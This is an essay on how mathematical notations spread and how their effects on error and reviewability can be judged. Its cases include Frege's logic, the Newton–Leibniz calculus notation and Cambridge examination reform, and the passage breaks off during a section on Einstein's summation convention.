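# Mathematical notation and the spread, accuracy and review of formal work, from the calculus to AI alignment theory

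## What a notation does and how its effects are measured

A mathematical notation is a system of written characters, with conventions for arranging them and, usually, rules for turning one arrangement into another. Mathematicians use notations to record results, calculate, prove theorems and communicate their work. Since the same mathematics can usually be written in several notations, historians, philosophers and psychologists have asked whether the choice of notation matters, and for what.

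To add 52 and 18 in Roman numerals, a person writes LII and XVIII, then combines the letters and sorts them by value, which gives LXVIIIII. Five I's make a V, leaving LXVV, and two V's make an X, leaving LXX, or 70. In Indo-Arabic digits, the person recalls that 2 and 8 make 10, writes the 0, carries the 1, and adds 5, 1 and 1 to get 7, which gives 70. The philosopher Dirk Schlimm works through this sum in *Mathematical Notations* (2024) and concludes that the Roman method is easier to learn. It requires only the order of the letters and an exchange rule for each, while the Indo-Arabic method requires a memorised table of sums for pairs of digits and some care with columns and carries. Once a person has memorised the table, the Indo-Arabic method has the advantage because it takes less writing. Roman numerals are on average about 2.6 times as long.

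Basic calculation works well in Roman numerals, as Schlimm notes, and Mesopotamian scribes had a place-value system before those numerals existed. The familiar claim that mathematics could not advance until Europeans gave up Roman numerals therefore needs more argument than it usually gets.

### Characters, primitives and rules

The smallest unit of a notation is a character, a mark such as 7 or + that users treat as a single item. An expression is an arrangement of characters, in a line (3 + 4) or in another layout, such as a fraction with one number above another. A notational system, in Schlimm's definition, is a set of systematically constructed expressions. It is a mathematical notation if it also has manipulation rules, which let a user turn one expression into another and learn something by doing so, as when x = 2 + 3 becomes x = 5. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because musicians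 use sheet music mainly to know what to play, but Bach composed some pieces by transforming the written notes.

Whoever designs a notation must also choose its primitives, the objects, relations and operations in its subject matter that it represents directly and does not build from others. Tally marks have two primitives: the number one, represented by a stroke, and addition, represented by putting strokes side by side. Decimal numerals give each number from zero to nine its own character and use position for the powers of ten. Neither numbers nor logic forces a particular choice of primitives. In logic, George Boole gave symbols to "and", "or" and "not" in 1854, Gottlob Frege used only "not" and "if … then" in 1879, and Jean Nicod needed only one connective, "not both", in 1917.

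Nicod's choice leaves only one connective to learn, but the formulas soon become very hard to read. If A ↑ B means "not both A and B", then "not A" is A ↑ A, "A and B" is (A ↑ B) ↑ (A ↑ B), and "A or B" is (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). At the other extreme, a notation with a separate character for every expression would have the shortest possible expressions but an endless list of characters to memorise. Charles Babbage, the designer of early calculating machines, argued in 1830 for compact symbols that the eye could catch at a glance, and most designers since have wanted the same. But shortening expressions always requires more symbols or conventions. Shortness is also awkward to measure. The Roman numeral M is shorter than 1000, and a web search that Schlimm ran turned up 1000 almost ten times as often as 999, so a fair average would weight each numeral by how often people write it.

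Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how people use the notation. Schlimm lists six aspects to consider: the subject matter, how people put the notation into words, the users and their mental resources, the tasks, the material on which people write, and the tradition of earlier notations. For example, English speakers break 15143982721 into groups of three digits because their number words go by thousands and millions, while Mandarin speakers typically use groups of four because theirs go by ten-thousands. The Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano recommended writing fractions on one line, as a/b, because extra vertical space made printing more expensive. Boole borrowed + and × from arithmetic to bring out a likeness between its laws and those of logic. This helps readers who already know arithmetic, but only up to a point, because some laws differ. If + means "or" and × means "and",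 then A + (B × C) always equals (A + B) × (A + C), but this is generally false for numbers: 1 + (2 × 3) is 7, and (1 + 2) × (1 + 3) is 12.

How well a notation works can depend as much on the task as on the symbols. A barman can keep a customer's tab by making a tally mark for each drink, writing down each price, or adding each price to the last total and writing the new one. Tallies are the quickest to add to. The running total is the slowest to update but the quickest to settle, while the list of prices leaves a long addition for the end of the evening. The best method depends on whether quick recording or quick settling matters more, and the answer may change if the customer orders drinks at different prices.

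### The same information, but more work

The standard vocabulary for such comparisons comes from a cognitive science paper, *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987). Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer from each one everything in the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, whatever a reader can infer quickly and easily from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other. The numerals 52 and LII are informationally equivalent, but the sum above shows why they need not be computationally equivalent.

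Their first worked example is a problem about pulleys. A weight hangs from one end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the other end helps to hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which passes over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley C also holds up the second weight. The problem is to find the second weight, given that nothing moves. If the first weight is 1, the first rope has a tension of 1 and pulls down on both sides of pulley A, so A pulls on the second rope with a force of 2. The second rope therefore has a tension of 2 and pulls up on both sides of pulley C, with a total force of 4. The first rope adds 1, so the second weight is 5.

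Most readers will want to sketch this, as did everyone Larkin and Simon observed. In a sketch, the facts needed for each step are next to those used in the step before, whereas in a list of sentences they are scattered, and the solver has to search the list for the mention of pulley C. Larkin and Simon modelled both versions as data for a problem-solving program with the same laws of physics, and in this example they attributed the diagram's advantage mainly to reduced search. Diagrams have a further advantage in geometry. A sentence can describe a line crossing two parallel lines without mentioning the eight angles that result, but anyone who draws the three lines can see all eight.

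The paper analyses a model and does not report a trial with students. It adds that a diagram helps only readers who have already learned to make inferences from diagrams, and offers this as the reason physics professors complain that students refuse to draw diagrams. Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences*, goes further and argues that Simon's method never compares two representations in themselves, only each representation together with a particular way of using it. That seems right, and binary numerals illustrate it, since they are long and tedious for a person with a pencil but convenient for an electronic circuit.

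Two notations that seem informationally equivalent may also record different things. Mathematicians usually draw a knot with a gap in the strand that passes underneath at each crossing. In the 1920s, James Alexander instead marked the lower strand with two dots. Schlimm points out that the dots also record a direction of travel along the knot, which the gaps do not. If readers did better with one of these notations, a researcher would still have to ask whether the extra information was responsible.

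### Uptake, error rate and reviewability

Calling a notation good can refer to any of three separate outcomes: many people use it, they make few mistakes with it, or others can check what they write in it.

Uptake is the use of a notation or theory by people other than its inventors, in their own work. A historian can measure it by counting and dating the papers, textbooks and lecture courses that use the notation. Citations are a weaker measure, because an author can cite a theory without using its notation.

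The error rate is how often people make mistakes when they read, calculate or translate with a notation. An experimenter can set the same problems in two notations and mark the answers. Laboratory studies of this kind have found effects from details as small as the spacing around a plus sign. Historians have to rely on examination scripts and published corrections, which contain only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

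Reviewability is how far a competent outsider can check a piece of formal work in a reasonable time. Possible measures are the hours a reviewer needs to reach a verdict, how often independent reviewers agree, and how many planted mistakes they find. High uptake does not guarantee reviewability, since a close group of specialists may all use a notation that nobody else can follow. Reviewability is somewhat urgent in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, because some researchers in the field write mathematical theories with new symbols and terms that an outsider has to learn before checking anything.

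Measuring an outcome is easier than showing that the notation caused it. A confounder is something else that changed along with the notation and could explain the outcome, and a new notation usually comes with several. The most obvious is the idea that the notation expresses. François Viète and René Descartes changed how geometry looked on the page when they brought algebra into it, but Schlimm argues that the real novelty was a mapping between the two subjects, each of which kept its own notation. Teachers and examiners are another confounder, because students have to use the notation that examiners will accept. So are printers and, more recently, software, which make some symbols easier to produce than others.

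Prestige also affects whether a notation spreads. The medieval mathematician al-Uqlidisi reported that people looked down on decimal numerals because their users worked on a dust board, which looked ugly in a scribe's hands. He proposed changing the characters and moving to ink and paper. Western European merchants and bankers were also slow to adopt the numerals. Among the historians Schlimm cites, Durham attributes their eventual success to Renaissance culture and education rather than any practical advantage, and Chrisomalis adds literacy, the printing press and the joining of local economies into larger ones. The numerals may still have been better for the work, but their spread is poor evidence of that.

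Familiarity may be the hardest confounder to remove. After years of learning a notation and picking up shortcuts, people find it natural and other notations clumsy. Psychologists therefore sometimes invent a notation and teach it to volunteers before testing them. Schlimm finds that experiments on the efficiency of notations in actual practice are rare, and that people often rely on anecdotes and questionable arguments instead.

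### Frege's logic without Frege's symbols

The history of modern logic includes a case in which ideas and notation went separate ways. Frege's *Begriffsschrift* ("concept script") of 1879 set out a logic that could handle "every" and "some" inside complicated statements, and did so in a branching, two-dimensional script. "If A, then B" looks roughly like this:

```
├──┬── B
   └── A
```

The condition goes on the lower branch and the consequence on the upper one. To infer B from "if A, then B" and A, the user cuts off the lower branch. The main connective is always at the far left, whereas in a modern formula it can be anywhere. The logical strokes are also separate from the letters. A practised reader can therefore learn a whole pattern of strokes, such as the one for "and", as a single sign.

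Frege's contemporaries were unimpressed by his notation. John Venn wrote in 1880 that the system seemed "cumbrous and inconvenient", though he admitted that he didn't know it well enough to work out problems with it. Frege's colleague Ernst Schröder objected to the length of the formulas. Schlimm replies that the formulas are long because Frege used few primitives, not because of the branching layout, and that a few extra symbols would have shortened them. This distinction is useful because a complaint about what a notation represents is easily mistaken for a complaint about how it looks.

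Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell then adopted Frege's ideas but not most of his script. In the preface to *Principia Mathematica* (1910), they wrote that their chief debt in logical analysis was to Frege and that they had followed Peano's notation as far as possible. Peano wrote formulas along a line, as in ordinary algebra. Logicians today use notations descended from that linear style. The best-known survivor of Frege's script is the sign ⊢, which marks a statement as asserted or proved.

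Printing costs, habit and Russell's influence all favoured linear notation, so the low uptake of Frege's branching script is not good evidence that it was a bad tool. Not all of the shared content comes from Frege, because the American logician Charles Peirce and his student Oscar Mitchell independently arrived at a logic of "every" and "some" in the 1880s. The episode shows that uptake of a theory and uptake of its notation should be counted separately.

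### Rival symbols and how they settle

Many notations besides Frege's script fell out of use. The historian Florian Cajori, whose two-volume survey of 1928 and 1929 is still the largest collection of its kind, counted at least twenty-seven symbols for roots in use at the end of the sixteenth century. He also found about thirty-four notations for decimal fractions, thirty-five for partial derivatives and at least half a dozen rival signs for equality. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz alone used several pairs of signs for "greater than" and "less than" in different publications.

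Mathematicians tried and failed to agree on common symbols in 1895, 1903 and 1908. Cajori, whom Schlimm quotes, blamed the participants, each of whom wanted "a perfect notation, which was, of course, the one he himself proposed". Notation looks more uniform a century later. International journals and the free typesetting program LaTeX are plausible reasons, but Schlimm thinks nobody has yet established what changed or why.

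Mathematical notation still varies between countries. *Notations Around the World* (Libbrecht, 2010) describes a census of symbols in textbooks, in which twelve and a half is 12.5 in some countries and 12,5 in others, and the greatest common divisor is gcd in English, ggT in German and pgcd in French. Libbrecht also corrected several papers on mathematical notation, which had stated that Russian and French authors put the two numbers in a binomial coefficient (the number of ways to choose k things from n) in opposite positions. He checked Russian sources and found that they write it the same way as the French. Specialists had repeated a false claim about a symbol that is easy to look up, which is a reason to doubt vaguer claims about who uses which notation.

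In *How Notations Evolve*, the computer scientists Zhang, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2026) try to describe more broadly how notations develop. They began with histories of notations in music, dance, chemistry, physics and programming, then added others, including juggling notation and systems for writing sign languages, until new cases stopped yielding new patterns. They found thirty-three patterns and grouped them into three social stages without sharp boundaries.

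The first stage is invention and incubation, in which inventors adapt notations they already know and try the result on varied examples. The next is dispersion and divergence, in which new users change the notation to suit their own purposes. John Gruber's Markdown, a simple way of marking up plain text, left some of its syntax ambiguous, and programmers wrote more than twenty implementations that do not always produce the same output. In the last stage, institutionalisation and sanctification, committees, software and teaching standardise the notation, and people may start to discount whatever it cannot express. The notation is then hard to change. SignWriting, a script for sign languages, at first showed signs as an observer sees them. In 1984 two Deaf staff members argued for showing them as the signer sees them, but the switch took more than four years because a decade of textbooks had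 used the observer's view.

The stages are useful as a description, but not for much more. Zhang and colleagues call the work an initial step, and they relied largely on other scholars' histories, many of which contain little about how inventors began. They also chose notations with a "well-established character and purpose", so failed notations appear mostly as rivals of famous ones. Because the method looks for what successful notations share, it cannot show how often notations with the same features disappeared.

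That limits what they can show about causes. They hold that both usability and social power affect which notation wins, and one of their examples is the equals sign. Robert Recorde introduced = in 1557, Descartes later used a different symbol, and for a time mathematicians chose between them largely according to how near they lived to Descartes. Cajori credited the final victory of = to the prestige of Leibniz, who used it. That may be right, but = is also quick to write and easy to recognise, and we can't test whether it would have won without Leibniz.

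## Newton's dots and Leibniz's d's

The contest between notations for the calculus was longer and is better documented than the one over the equals sign. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz independently invented the calculus in the later seventeenth century as a way to calculate rates of change and areas, and each had his own notation. British mathematicians used Newton's for more than a century, while most of the Continent used Leibniz's. By the end of that time, nearly all the leading mathematicians worked on the Continent, and many people have blamed the notation.

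### One problem, two notations

Newton pictured a variable quantity as flowing in time. He called the quantity a fluent and its rate of change a fluxion, which he wrote with a dot. If x is the distance a cart has travelled, ẋ is its speed, and ẍ is the rate at which the speed changes.

Leibniz thought in terms of small differences. In his notation, dx is an infinitely small change in x, dy is the change in y that goes with it, and the ratio of dy to dx is the steepness of a curve. For the reverse process, adding up small pieces to find an area, he wrote ∫, a stretched S for "sum". So ∫ y dx is the total area of many thin strips, each y high and dx wide. According to Tou's *Math Origins* (2021), Leibniz first published the d in 1684, and John Wallis used the dots in an algebra book of 1693.

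Suppose that y = u² and u = x². To find how fast y changes relative to x, a student needs the chain rule, which combines the two steps. The rate of change of u² relative to u is 2u, so in Leibniz's notation

dy/dx = dy/du × du/dx = 2u × 2x = 4x³.

The du's appear to cancel, as in ordinary fractions, so a student who has forgotten the chain rule can reconstruct it. In Newton's notation, ẏ = 2uu̇ and u̇ = 2xẋ. Substituting the second equation into the first takes no more work and gives ẏ = 4x³ẋ, so ẏ/ẋ = 4x³. The student can also cancel the u̇'s in ẏ/ẋ = ẏ/u̇ × u̇/ẋ, with more justification than Leibniz had for cancelling the du's, because the dotted letters stand for ordinary finite speeds.

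A change of variable in an integral also works much the same way in both notations. To find ∫ 2x(x² + 1)³ dx, let u = x² + 1. Then du = 2x dx, so the integral becomes ∫ u³ du, which is u⁴/4, or (x² + 1)⁴/4, plus a constant. The dx is part of the expression, so anyone who writes u³ dx by mistake can see that the variables don't match. A Newtonian looks for the fluent whose fluxion is 2x(x² + 1)³ẋ, notices that u̇ = 2xẋ, rewrites the fluxion as u³u̇ and also gets u⁴/4. But the British had no generally accepted sign as convenient as ∫, and often wrote "the fluent of" in words.

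The difference becomes more important when an integral is part of a larger formula, or when several quantities can vary separately. In 1740 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut wrote to Leonhard Euler about a rule Alexis Fontaine had found. If μ depends on both x and y, the change in ∫ μ dx when only y varies is dy ∫ (dμ/dy) dx. For μ = x²y, the integral is x³y/3, which changes at the rate x³/3 as y varies. The rule gives the same answer, since dμ/dy is x² and integrating that with respect to x gives x³/3.

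In this formula, dμ/dy shows which variable is changing. A Newtonian would have had to add an explanation or a further convention to show this, because a dot marks a fluxion, which is a rate of change in time. Tou credits Fontaine with introducing fractions for this purpose in a manuscript of 1738, so some of what later reformers admired as Leibniz's notation was introduced after his death.

### Where the fraction misleads

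The second derivative is the rate at which dy/dx itself changes, and it is usually written d²y/dx². This symbol also looks like a fraction but does not behave like one. With y = u² and u = x² again, d²y/du² is 2 and (du/dx)² is 4x². If the symbols cancelled, d²y/dx² would be 2 × 4x², or 8x². But y is x⁴, so dy/dx is 4x³ and the second derivative is 12x².

The missing 4x² comes from the product in the chain rule. As x changes, dy/du and du/dx both change, and each contributes a term:

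d²y/dx² = d²y/du² × (du/dx)² + dy/du × d²u/dx² = 2 × 4x² + 2x² × 2 = 12x².

Cancelling amounts to assuming that du/dx is constant, which would be true if u grew in proportion to x. Here u is x², which grows faster and faster.

With dots, the student starts from ẏ = 2uu̇ and differentiates the product, which gives ÿ = 2u̇² + 2uü. If x flows at a steady rate of 1, then u̇ = 2x and ü = 2, so ÿ = 8x² + 4x² = 12x². The extra term comes from ordinary differentiation, and nothing in the notation appears to cancel. Leibniz's original differentials also produce the term, as ddy = 2du² + 2u ddu, so the mistake comes from the fraction rather than the letter d.

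The notation for rates with several variables can mislead in the same way. Mathematicians now write these rates with a curled d. If x + y + z = 0, for example, ∂x/∂y is the rate at which x changes with y while z stays fixed. Raising y by 1 then lowers x by 1, so ∂x/∂y is −1, and ∂y/∂z and ∂z/∂x are −1 for the same reason. The product of the three rates is therefore −1, although cancelling the terms as in ordinary fractions would give 1.

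Neither notation is better for every task, and many physicists still use dots. When time is the only independent variable, there is no need to name it in each derivative, and ẍ = −x is quicker to write than d²x/dt² = −x.

### The story of British decline

In the familiar story, a quarrel over whether Leibniz had stolen the calculus from Newton turned the British against Continental mathematics. They kept using Newton's dots and geometrical proofs, and fell behind. Linda Hall Library's *George Peacock* (2024) gives a recent version, in which attachment to Newton's notation cut English mathematicians off from French advances. Rouse Ball (1908), in *The Introduction of Analysis into England*, put more weight on isolation and devotion to geometry. The explanations differ because notation did not dictate method, and many mathematicians did algebra with dots.

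Much of the story comes from people who were campaigning for change. *La época del punto* ("The Dot-Age") (Guicciardini, 2007) traces it to reformers of around 1800, such as John Playfair, John Toplis and Robert Woodhouse, and especially to the Analytical Society, a group of Cambridge students who wanted the university to adopt French methods and Leibniz's notation. In the preface to the society's only volume of papers, two of its members wrote that the calculus had drooped in British soil and that "we now have to re-import the exotic" (quoted in *The Making of Peacock's Treatise on Algebra*, Fisch, 1999).

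One of the two was Charles Babbage, who also suggested a title for the volume that set "pure D-ism" against "the Dot-age of the University", punning on deism and dotage. Babbage explained in *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864) that senior members of the university had been hinting that the students were young infidels. Guicciardini remarks that reformers tend to paint a gloomy picture of the past. This is a reason to check their account, but it does not refute it.

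### The historians' case against it

Until about 1740, the difference in notation was a small obstacle. In a review for the Mathematical Association of America, the historian Jeremy Gray accepts Guicciardini's finding that British and Continental mathematicians could easily read each other's work and convert dots into d's. They could also move between geometrical and algebraic arguments.

Even hostile readers could follow Newton's *Principia*, although he had written most of it as geometry. During the quarrel over the invention of the calculus, the Bernoulli family searched it for mistakes and found very few. Johann Bernoulli accused Newton of failing to prove that an inverse-square law of gravity produces orbits that are ellipses or other conic sections. Newton had explained this obscurely, but Bernoulli eventually withdrew the charge.

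Christiaan Huygens had a more basic difficulty with the *Principia*. He wrote in the ancient language of proportions, which allows lengths to be compared with lengths and times with times, but never a length with a time. He could state that two distances were in the same ratio as the squares of two times, but he could not accept an equation that linked distance directly to time, as Newton's equations did. Replacing the dots with d's would not have settled this disagreement, because it was about which relations a notation should allow.

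Results also crossed the Channel in both directions, and, as with Frege's logic, the ideas could spread without the notation. Guicciardini, in *The Reception of Newton's Method of Series and Fluxions in Eighteenth-Century Europe*, gives Brook Taylor's series, De Moivre's theorem and the Stirling numbers as examples of British results that Continental mathematicians learned and used. Several British authors acknowledged that they had drawn on the Bernoullis' work. French writers such as Jean d'Alembert and Sylvestre Lacroix adopted Newton's idea of basing the calculus on limits, but continued to write d's. The Italian mathematician Maria Agnesi also wrote d's, which the English translation of her textbook replaced with dots.

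Colin Maclaurin is the most important case. Grabiner (1997), in *Was Newton's Calculus a Dead End?*, showed that his *Treatise of Fluxions* (1742) influenced mainstream mathematics on the Continent, where Clairaut and Pierre-Simon Laplace read it. The treatise had a reputation as a huge geometrical work, widely praised but unread, yet only the first of its two books is mainly geometrical. The second begins with a defence of symbolic notation, proves the rules of the calculus again more algebraically, and contains most of the new results that mattered to Continental readers. A follower of Newton who wrote in dots could therefore value symbolic calculation and do it well enough to interest French mathematicians.

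The dates also make it harder to believe the familiar story that the dots held British mathematics back, since they seem to have done little harm for the first forty years of the eighteenth century. Guicciardini (1989), in the *Conclusion* of *The Development of Newtonian Calculus in Britain*, agrees that there was a crisis but places it later than usual. Roger Cotes, Taylor, James Stirling and Maclaurin did original work in those four decades. The British began to lose ground in the 1740s, and by mid-century only Thomas Simpson and John Landen were producing new results.

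The older view gets some support from a change in mathematics itself. Problems with several independent variables became more important around the middle of the century, just as Fontaine's fractions were spreading, and plain dots suit such problems badly. But the British could have adapted their notation by writing ż/ẋ for the rate at which z changes when only x flows, which would have served the same purpose as Fontaine's fraction. The dots alone do not explain why so few people in Britain were working on problems that required such notation.

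Gray attributes the Leibnizian tradition's decisive advantage to the concept of a function, not to any superiority of d's over dots. A function is a rule or expression that gives one quantity in terms of another. Newton and Leibniz had applied the calculus mainly to curves and the quantities connected with them. Euler made functions central and rewrote mechanics as a set of differential equations, in which the unknown is a function. For example, a planet's position becomes a function of time, and the law of gravity becomes an equation that this function has to satisfy.

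Gray's argument is plausible, but it is a historian's judgment in a short review. It gives a reason to doubt that the d's were the main cause, but it doesn't show that notation in general made no difference, since functions also brought their own notation, including f(x).

### What survives of the older view

The decline of British mathematics was still real, even if it started late and the reformers misdescribed its causes. In his later work, Guicciardini calls the received view "not altogether wrong". He observes in a talk abstract, *Reconsidering the "decline of 18C British mathematics"* (2024), that even the best recent histories of eighteenth-century mathematics mention very few British mathematicians from after 1750, and those only in passing.

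Leibniz's integral sign also helped. Gray, who otherwise gives the notation little credit, accepts that it was "distinctly advantageous". With ∫ and dx, a mathematician can put an integral inside another formula, differentiate it or integrate it again, and still see which variable is which. Clairaut's formula of 1740 is short for this reason. Leibniz's notation suited Continental mathematicians, who used symbols more and wanted this kind of routine manipulation. Newton and his closest followers preferred to interpret each step geometrically.

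Babbage's recollections fit this fairly well. He arrived at Cambridge able to work "with equal facility" in dots, d's and Joseph-Louis Lagrange's dashes (y′ for a derivative), at least for what he called his very moderate amount of mathematics. He became convinced of the "superior power" of Leibniz's notation only after reading Euler and others in the journals of the Continental academies. Perhaps the advantage appears only in harder problems. But Babbage met the d's in the work of the best mathematicians in Europe, and his admiration for them may have influenced his opinion of their notation.

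### How Cambridge changed its notation

Woodhouse, a Cambridge mathematician, explained and used Leibniz's notation in *Principles of Analytical Calculation* (1803). Dubbey (1978), in *The Analytical Society*, calls it probably the first British book in more than a century to do so consistently, but doubts that it persuaded many of Woodhouse's colleagues. Babbage learned the notation from the book before he came to Cambridge. When he took a mathematical difficulty to his tutor there, the tutor replied that the question would not be asked in the Senate House, where the university held its examinations, and was therefore of no consequence.

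Babbage, John Herschel, George Peacock and a few others founded the Analytical Society in 1811 or 1812 (historians disagree on the year). According to Babbage, it began as a joke. People at Cambridge were arguing about whether to distribute Bibles with or without explanatory notes, and he drafted a parody proposing a society to translate a calculus textbook by Lacroix, spread the d's and condemn "the heresy of dots". In it, he also declared Lacroix's book so perfect that it needed no notes.

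The real translation of Lacroix appeared in 1816 with more than a hundred pages of notes. Fisch attributes the delay to Peacock, who insisted on the notes because he disagreed with much in Lacroix's presentation. Peacock disliked Lacroix's use of limits as the basis of the calculus and preferred Lagrange's use of infinite series. Even the leaders of the campaign for the d's disagreed about the theory behind them, but Peacock left Lacroix's notation alone.

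A textbook alone could not change Cambridge's notation while the examiners still used dots. In 1817 Peacock became one of the two moderators, who set questions for the Tripos, Cambridge's honours examination in mathematics. He used dy/dx in his questions, which caused an outcry. According to *Peacock, George* (Becher, 2004), the clergymen who ran the university distrusted French mathematics after the Revolution and the wars with Napoleon, and Peacock feared official proceedings against him.

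Linda Hall Library dates this first paper to 1818 and adds that candidates who did not know Leibniz's notation had no chance. The date is wrong, because William Whewell, a friend of the reformers, described the controversy in a letter to Herschel on 6 March 1817. Eleven days later Peacock wrote to Herschel, promising to continue with reform. The moderators in 1818 were Fearon Fallows and William French, not Peacock. The claim about candidates does not fit 1817 either, because Peacock translated the new notation into dots at the foot of his papers, as Becher reports, and his fellow moderator, John White, kept to the old notation.

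In his letter, Whewell complained about the mathematics, not the symbols. He wrote that Peacock had "stripped his analysis of its applications and turned it naked among them". MacTutor's *George Peacock*, a biography on the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics site, quotes the passage at length. Whewell would have set difficult physical problems that people could see their own methods couldn't solve, so that they would be grateful for the new one.

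Peacock concluded that the 1817 papers had achieved nothing, though historians often treat them as the turning point. The lasting change came in 1819, when he was moderator again, with Richard Gwatkin, another founder of the Analytical Society. Both used Leibniz's notation, and Becher dates its general use at Cambridge from that year. Peacock also put a large amount of traditional applied mathematics into the oral part of the examination, partly to appease his opponents. In 1820 he, Babbage and Herschel published a collection of worked examples, which suited Cambridge's habit of teaching through problems. Whewell, who was a moderator that year with Henry Wilkinson, another founder of the society, also used the d's.

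The Tripos was a powerful way to spread a notation because few people controlled it. Moderators had wide freedom over what they set, and some added new topics without the approval of the university's senate, a practice that Peacock later helped to restrain. Students who wanted a high place had to learn whatever the moderators were likely to ask, and their tutors had to teach it. A single college had less influence. Around 1830, St John's College adopted another notation, dₓy, in its lectures and its own examinations, but Peacock and the mathematician Augustus De Morgan opposed it, and it did not spread through the university.

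*Mathematical analysis and physical astronomy in Great Britain and Ireland, 1790-1831* (Craik, 2016) describes many British and Irish mathematicians who read, reviewed, summarised or translated French work before 1816, and some who extended it. They include Playfair and William Wallace in Scotland and John Brinkley in Ireland. The Scottish mathematician James Ivory used Leibniz's notation in a paper for the Royal Society in 1809. Craik therefore calls the Cambridge reformers "neither first nor alone" in their interest in Continental mathematics, and quotes Guicciardini's complaint that historians had relied too much on the reformers' own recollections.

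This evidence is mostly about the uptake of French mathematics, which is not quite the same as uptake of the d's, because a reviewer could summarise Laplace and still use Newton's dots in other work. But it shows that knowledge of Continental methods had reached Britain well before Cambridge's examiners required the symbols.

### Cause and effect

The evidence that examiners spread the notation at Cambridge is fairly strong. Woodhouse's book had been out for sixteen years without changing the university's habits, and the d's became normal within a few years of Peacock's first examination paper. The Lacroix translation probably helped, since students needed a text to learn from, but the examination gave them a reason to read it.

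It is much harder to say whether the new notation improved British mathematics. Craik calls Leibniz's notation superior and credits the modernised Tripos with rapid improvement. But the examination changed in content as well as notation, and conditions outside it changed too. Britain had nothing like the academies in Paris, Berlin and St Petersburg, which paid mathematicians to do research. The Royal Society paid its fellows nothing, and it became markedly hostile to mathematics under Joseph Banks, its president from 1778 to 1820. War made foreign books scarce, and Babbage had to pay seven guineas for Lacroix's large treatise on the calculus, which he had expected to cost two. Peace came in 1815, and new scientific societies followed in 1820 and 1831.

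A historian could separate the effect of notation from these confounders by comparing mathematicians who had the same training and books but wrote in different symbols. Maclaurin provides part of that comparison, since he did algebraic work of Continental quality in dots. His work shows that this was possible, but not how much extra effort the dots required or how many mistakes they caused. Peacock's 1817 papers, which gave their questions in both notations, were almost the right experiment. But every candidate could read both versions, and nearly all had learned the calculus in dots, so even a complete set of marked scripts would not show which notation was easier to use.

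## Einstein's summation convention

Albert Einstein's summation convention, which he published in 1916, leaves out the summation sign Σ, whereas the Cambridge reformers had replaced one set of symbols with another. If the same index, or label, appears twice in a term, the reader adds up that term over every value of the index. Physicists learned the rule along with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Programmers now use a modified version to build neural networks.

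### Vectors, tensors and indices

A vector is a quantity with a size and a direction, such as a walk across a field. To calculate with it, a physicist chooses coordinate axes and records one number, called a component, for each axis. If a walk d goes 3 metres east and 4 metres north, then d¹ = 3 and d² = 4. The raised numbers are labels, not powers, and dⁱ stands for either component.

Suppose the ground gets warmer by 2 degrees per metre towards the east and by 1 degree per metre towards the north. Call these rates t₁ and t₂. Over the whole walk the temperature rises by t₁d¹ + t₂d² = 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 degrees. With the convention, this sum is written tᵢdⁱ.

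The position of an index, upper or lower, shows how the components change when the coordinates change. In centimetres, the components of the walk grow to 300 and 400, while the rates shrink to 0.02 and 0.01 degrees per centimetre. The temperature still rises by 10 degrees. Pairing an upper index with a lower one always gives a result that does not depend on the coordinates.

A tensor can have any number of indices. A single number has none, a vector has one, and a tensor with two can be laid out as a table. In physics, the components of a tensor must also follow fixed rules when the coordinates change. If the components are all zero in one coordinate system, these rules make them zero in every other. A law that sets a tensor equal to zero therefore holds in all coordinates, and Einstein wanted a law of gravity that did this.

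General relativity starts from a formula for the distance ds between two neighbouring points, known as the line element. On flat paper, Pythagoras's theorem gives ds² = (dx¹)² + (dx²)². Curved spacetime has four coordinates, and every product of two coordinate differences can contribute, each with its own coefficient:

```
ds² = g₁₁dx¹dx¹ + g₁₂dx¹dx² + g₁₃dx¹dx³ + g₁₄dx¹dx⁴
    + g₂₁dx²dx¹ + g₂₂dx²dx² + g₂₃dx²dx³ + g₂₄dx²dx⁴
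    + g₃₁dx³dx¹ + g₃₂dx³dx² + g₃₃dx³dx³ + g₃₄dx³dx⁴
    + g₄₁dx⁴dx¹ + g₄₂dx⁴dx² + g₄₃dx⁴dx³ + g₄₄dx⁴dx⁴
```

With the convention, all of this becomes ds² = gᵢⱼdxⁱdxʲ. Both i and j appear twice, so the reader sums over each from 1 to 4. The coefficients gᵢⱼ form the metric tensor, and because gᵢⱼ always equals gⱼᵢ, at most ten of the sixteen are distinct.

Most of the saving comes from the indices rather than the convention. ΣᵢΣⱼ gᵢⱼdxⁱdxʲ is only slightly longer than gᵢⱼdxⁱdxʲ. The summation signs are more of a nuisance in long calculations. For example, changing coordinates for a tensor with four indices takes four sums, and in four dimensions each new component has 256 terms.

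### A check on every line

An index that appears once in a term is free, and every term on both sides of an equation must have the same free indices. No index may appear three times in a term, because the reader could not tell which two to pair.

Suppose that a student wants to multiply a vector w by the number uᵢvⁱ and writes

rⁱ = uᵢvⁱwⁱ.

The index i appears three times on the right, so something is wrong. If u is (1, 2), v is (3, 4) and w is (5, 6), one reader might multiply matching components and get (15, 48), while another might add those products and get 63. The student meant rⁱ = uⱼvʲwⁱ, which is 11 times w, or (55, 66). Writing rⁱ = uⱼvʲwᵏ would also have been a visible mistake, because the free index is i on the left and k on the right.

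As with a check of units, a formula can pass these checks and still be wrong. The formula rⁱ = uⱼwʲvⁱ obeys both rules, but it multiplies the wrong vector and gives (51, 68). The checks also don't catch wrong signs or missing factors of 2.

Einstein first stated the convention in a letter to the physicist Paul Ehrenfest in January 1916. The editors of his papers note three places in the letter where he wrote the wrong index, one of which somebody, presumably Ehrenfest, corrected in red pencil. The convention does not prevent such slips, though it may make some of them easier to find.

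### From Ricci to Einstein

The Italian mathematician Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro developed tensor calculus in the 1880s and 1890s and called it the absolute differential calculus. In 1901 he and his former student Tullio Levi-Civita published a review of it. *Einstein's Apple and Relativity's Gravitational Field* (2009) praises the review's "clever use of upper and lower indices".

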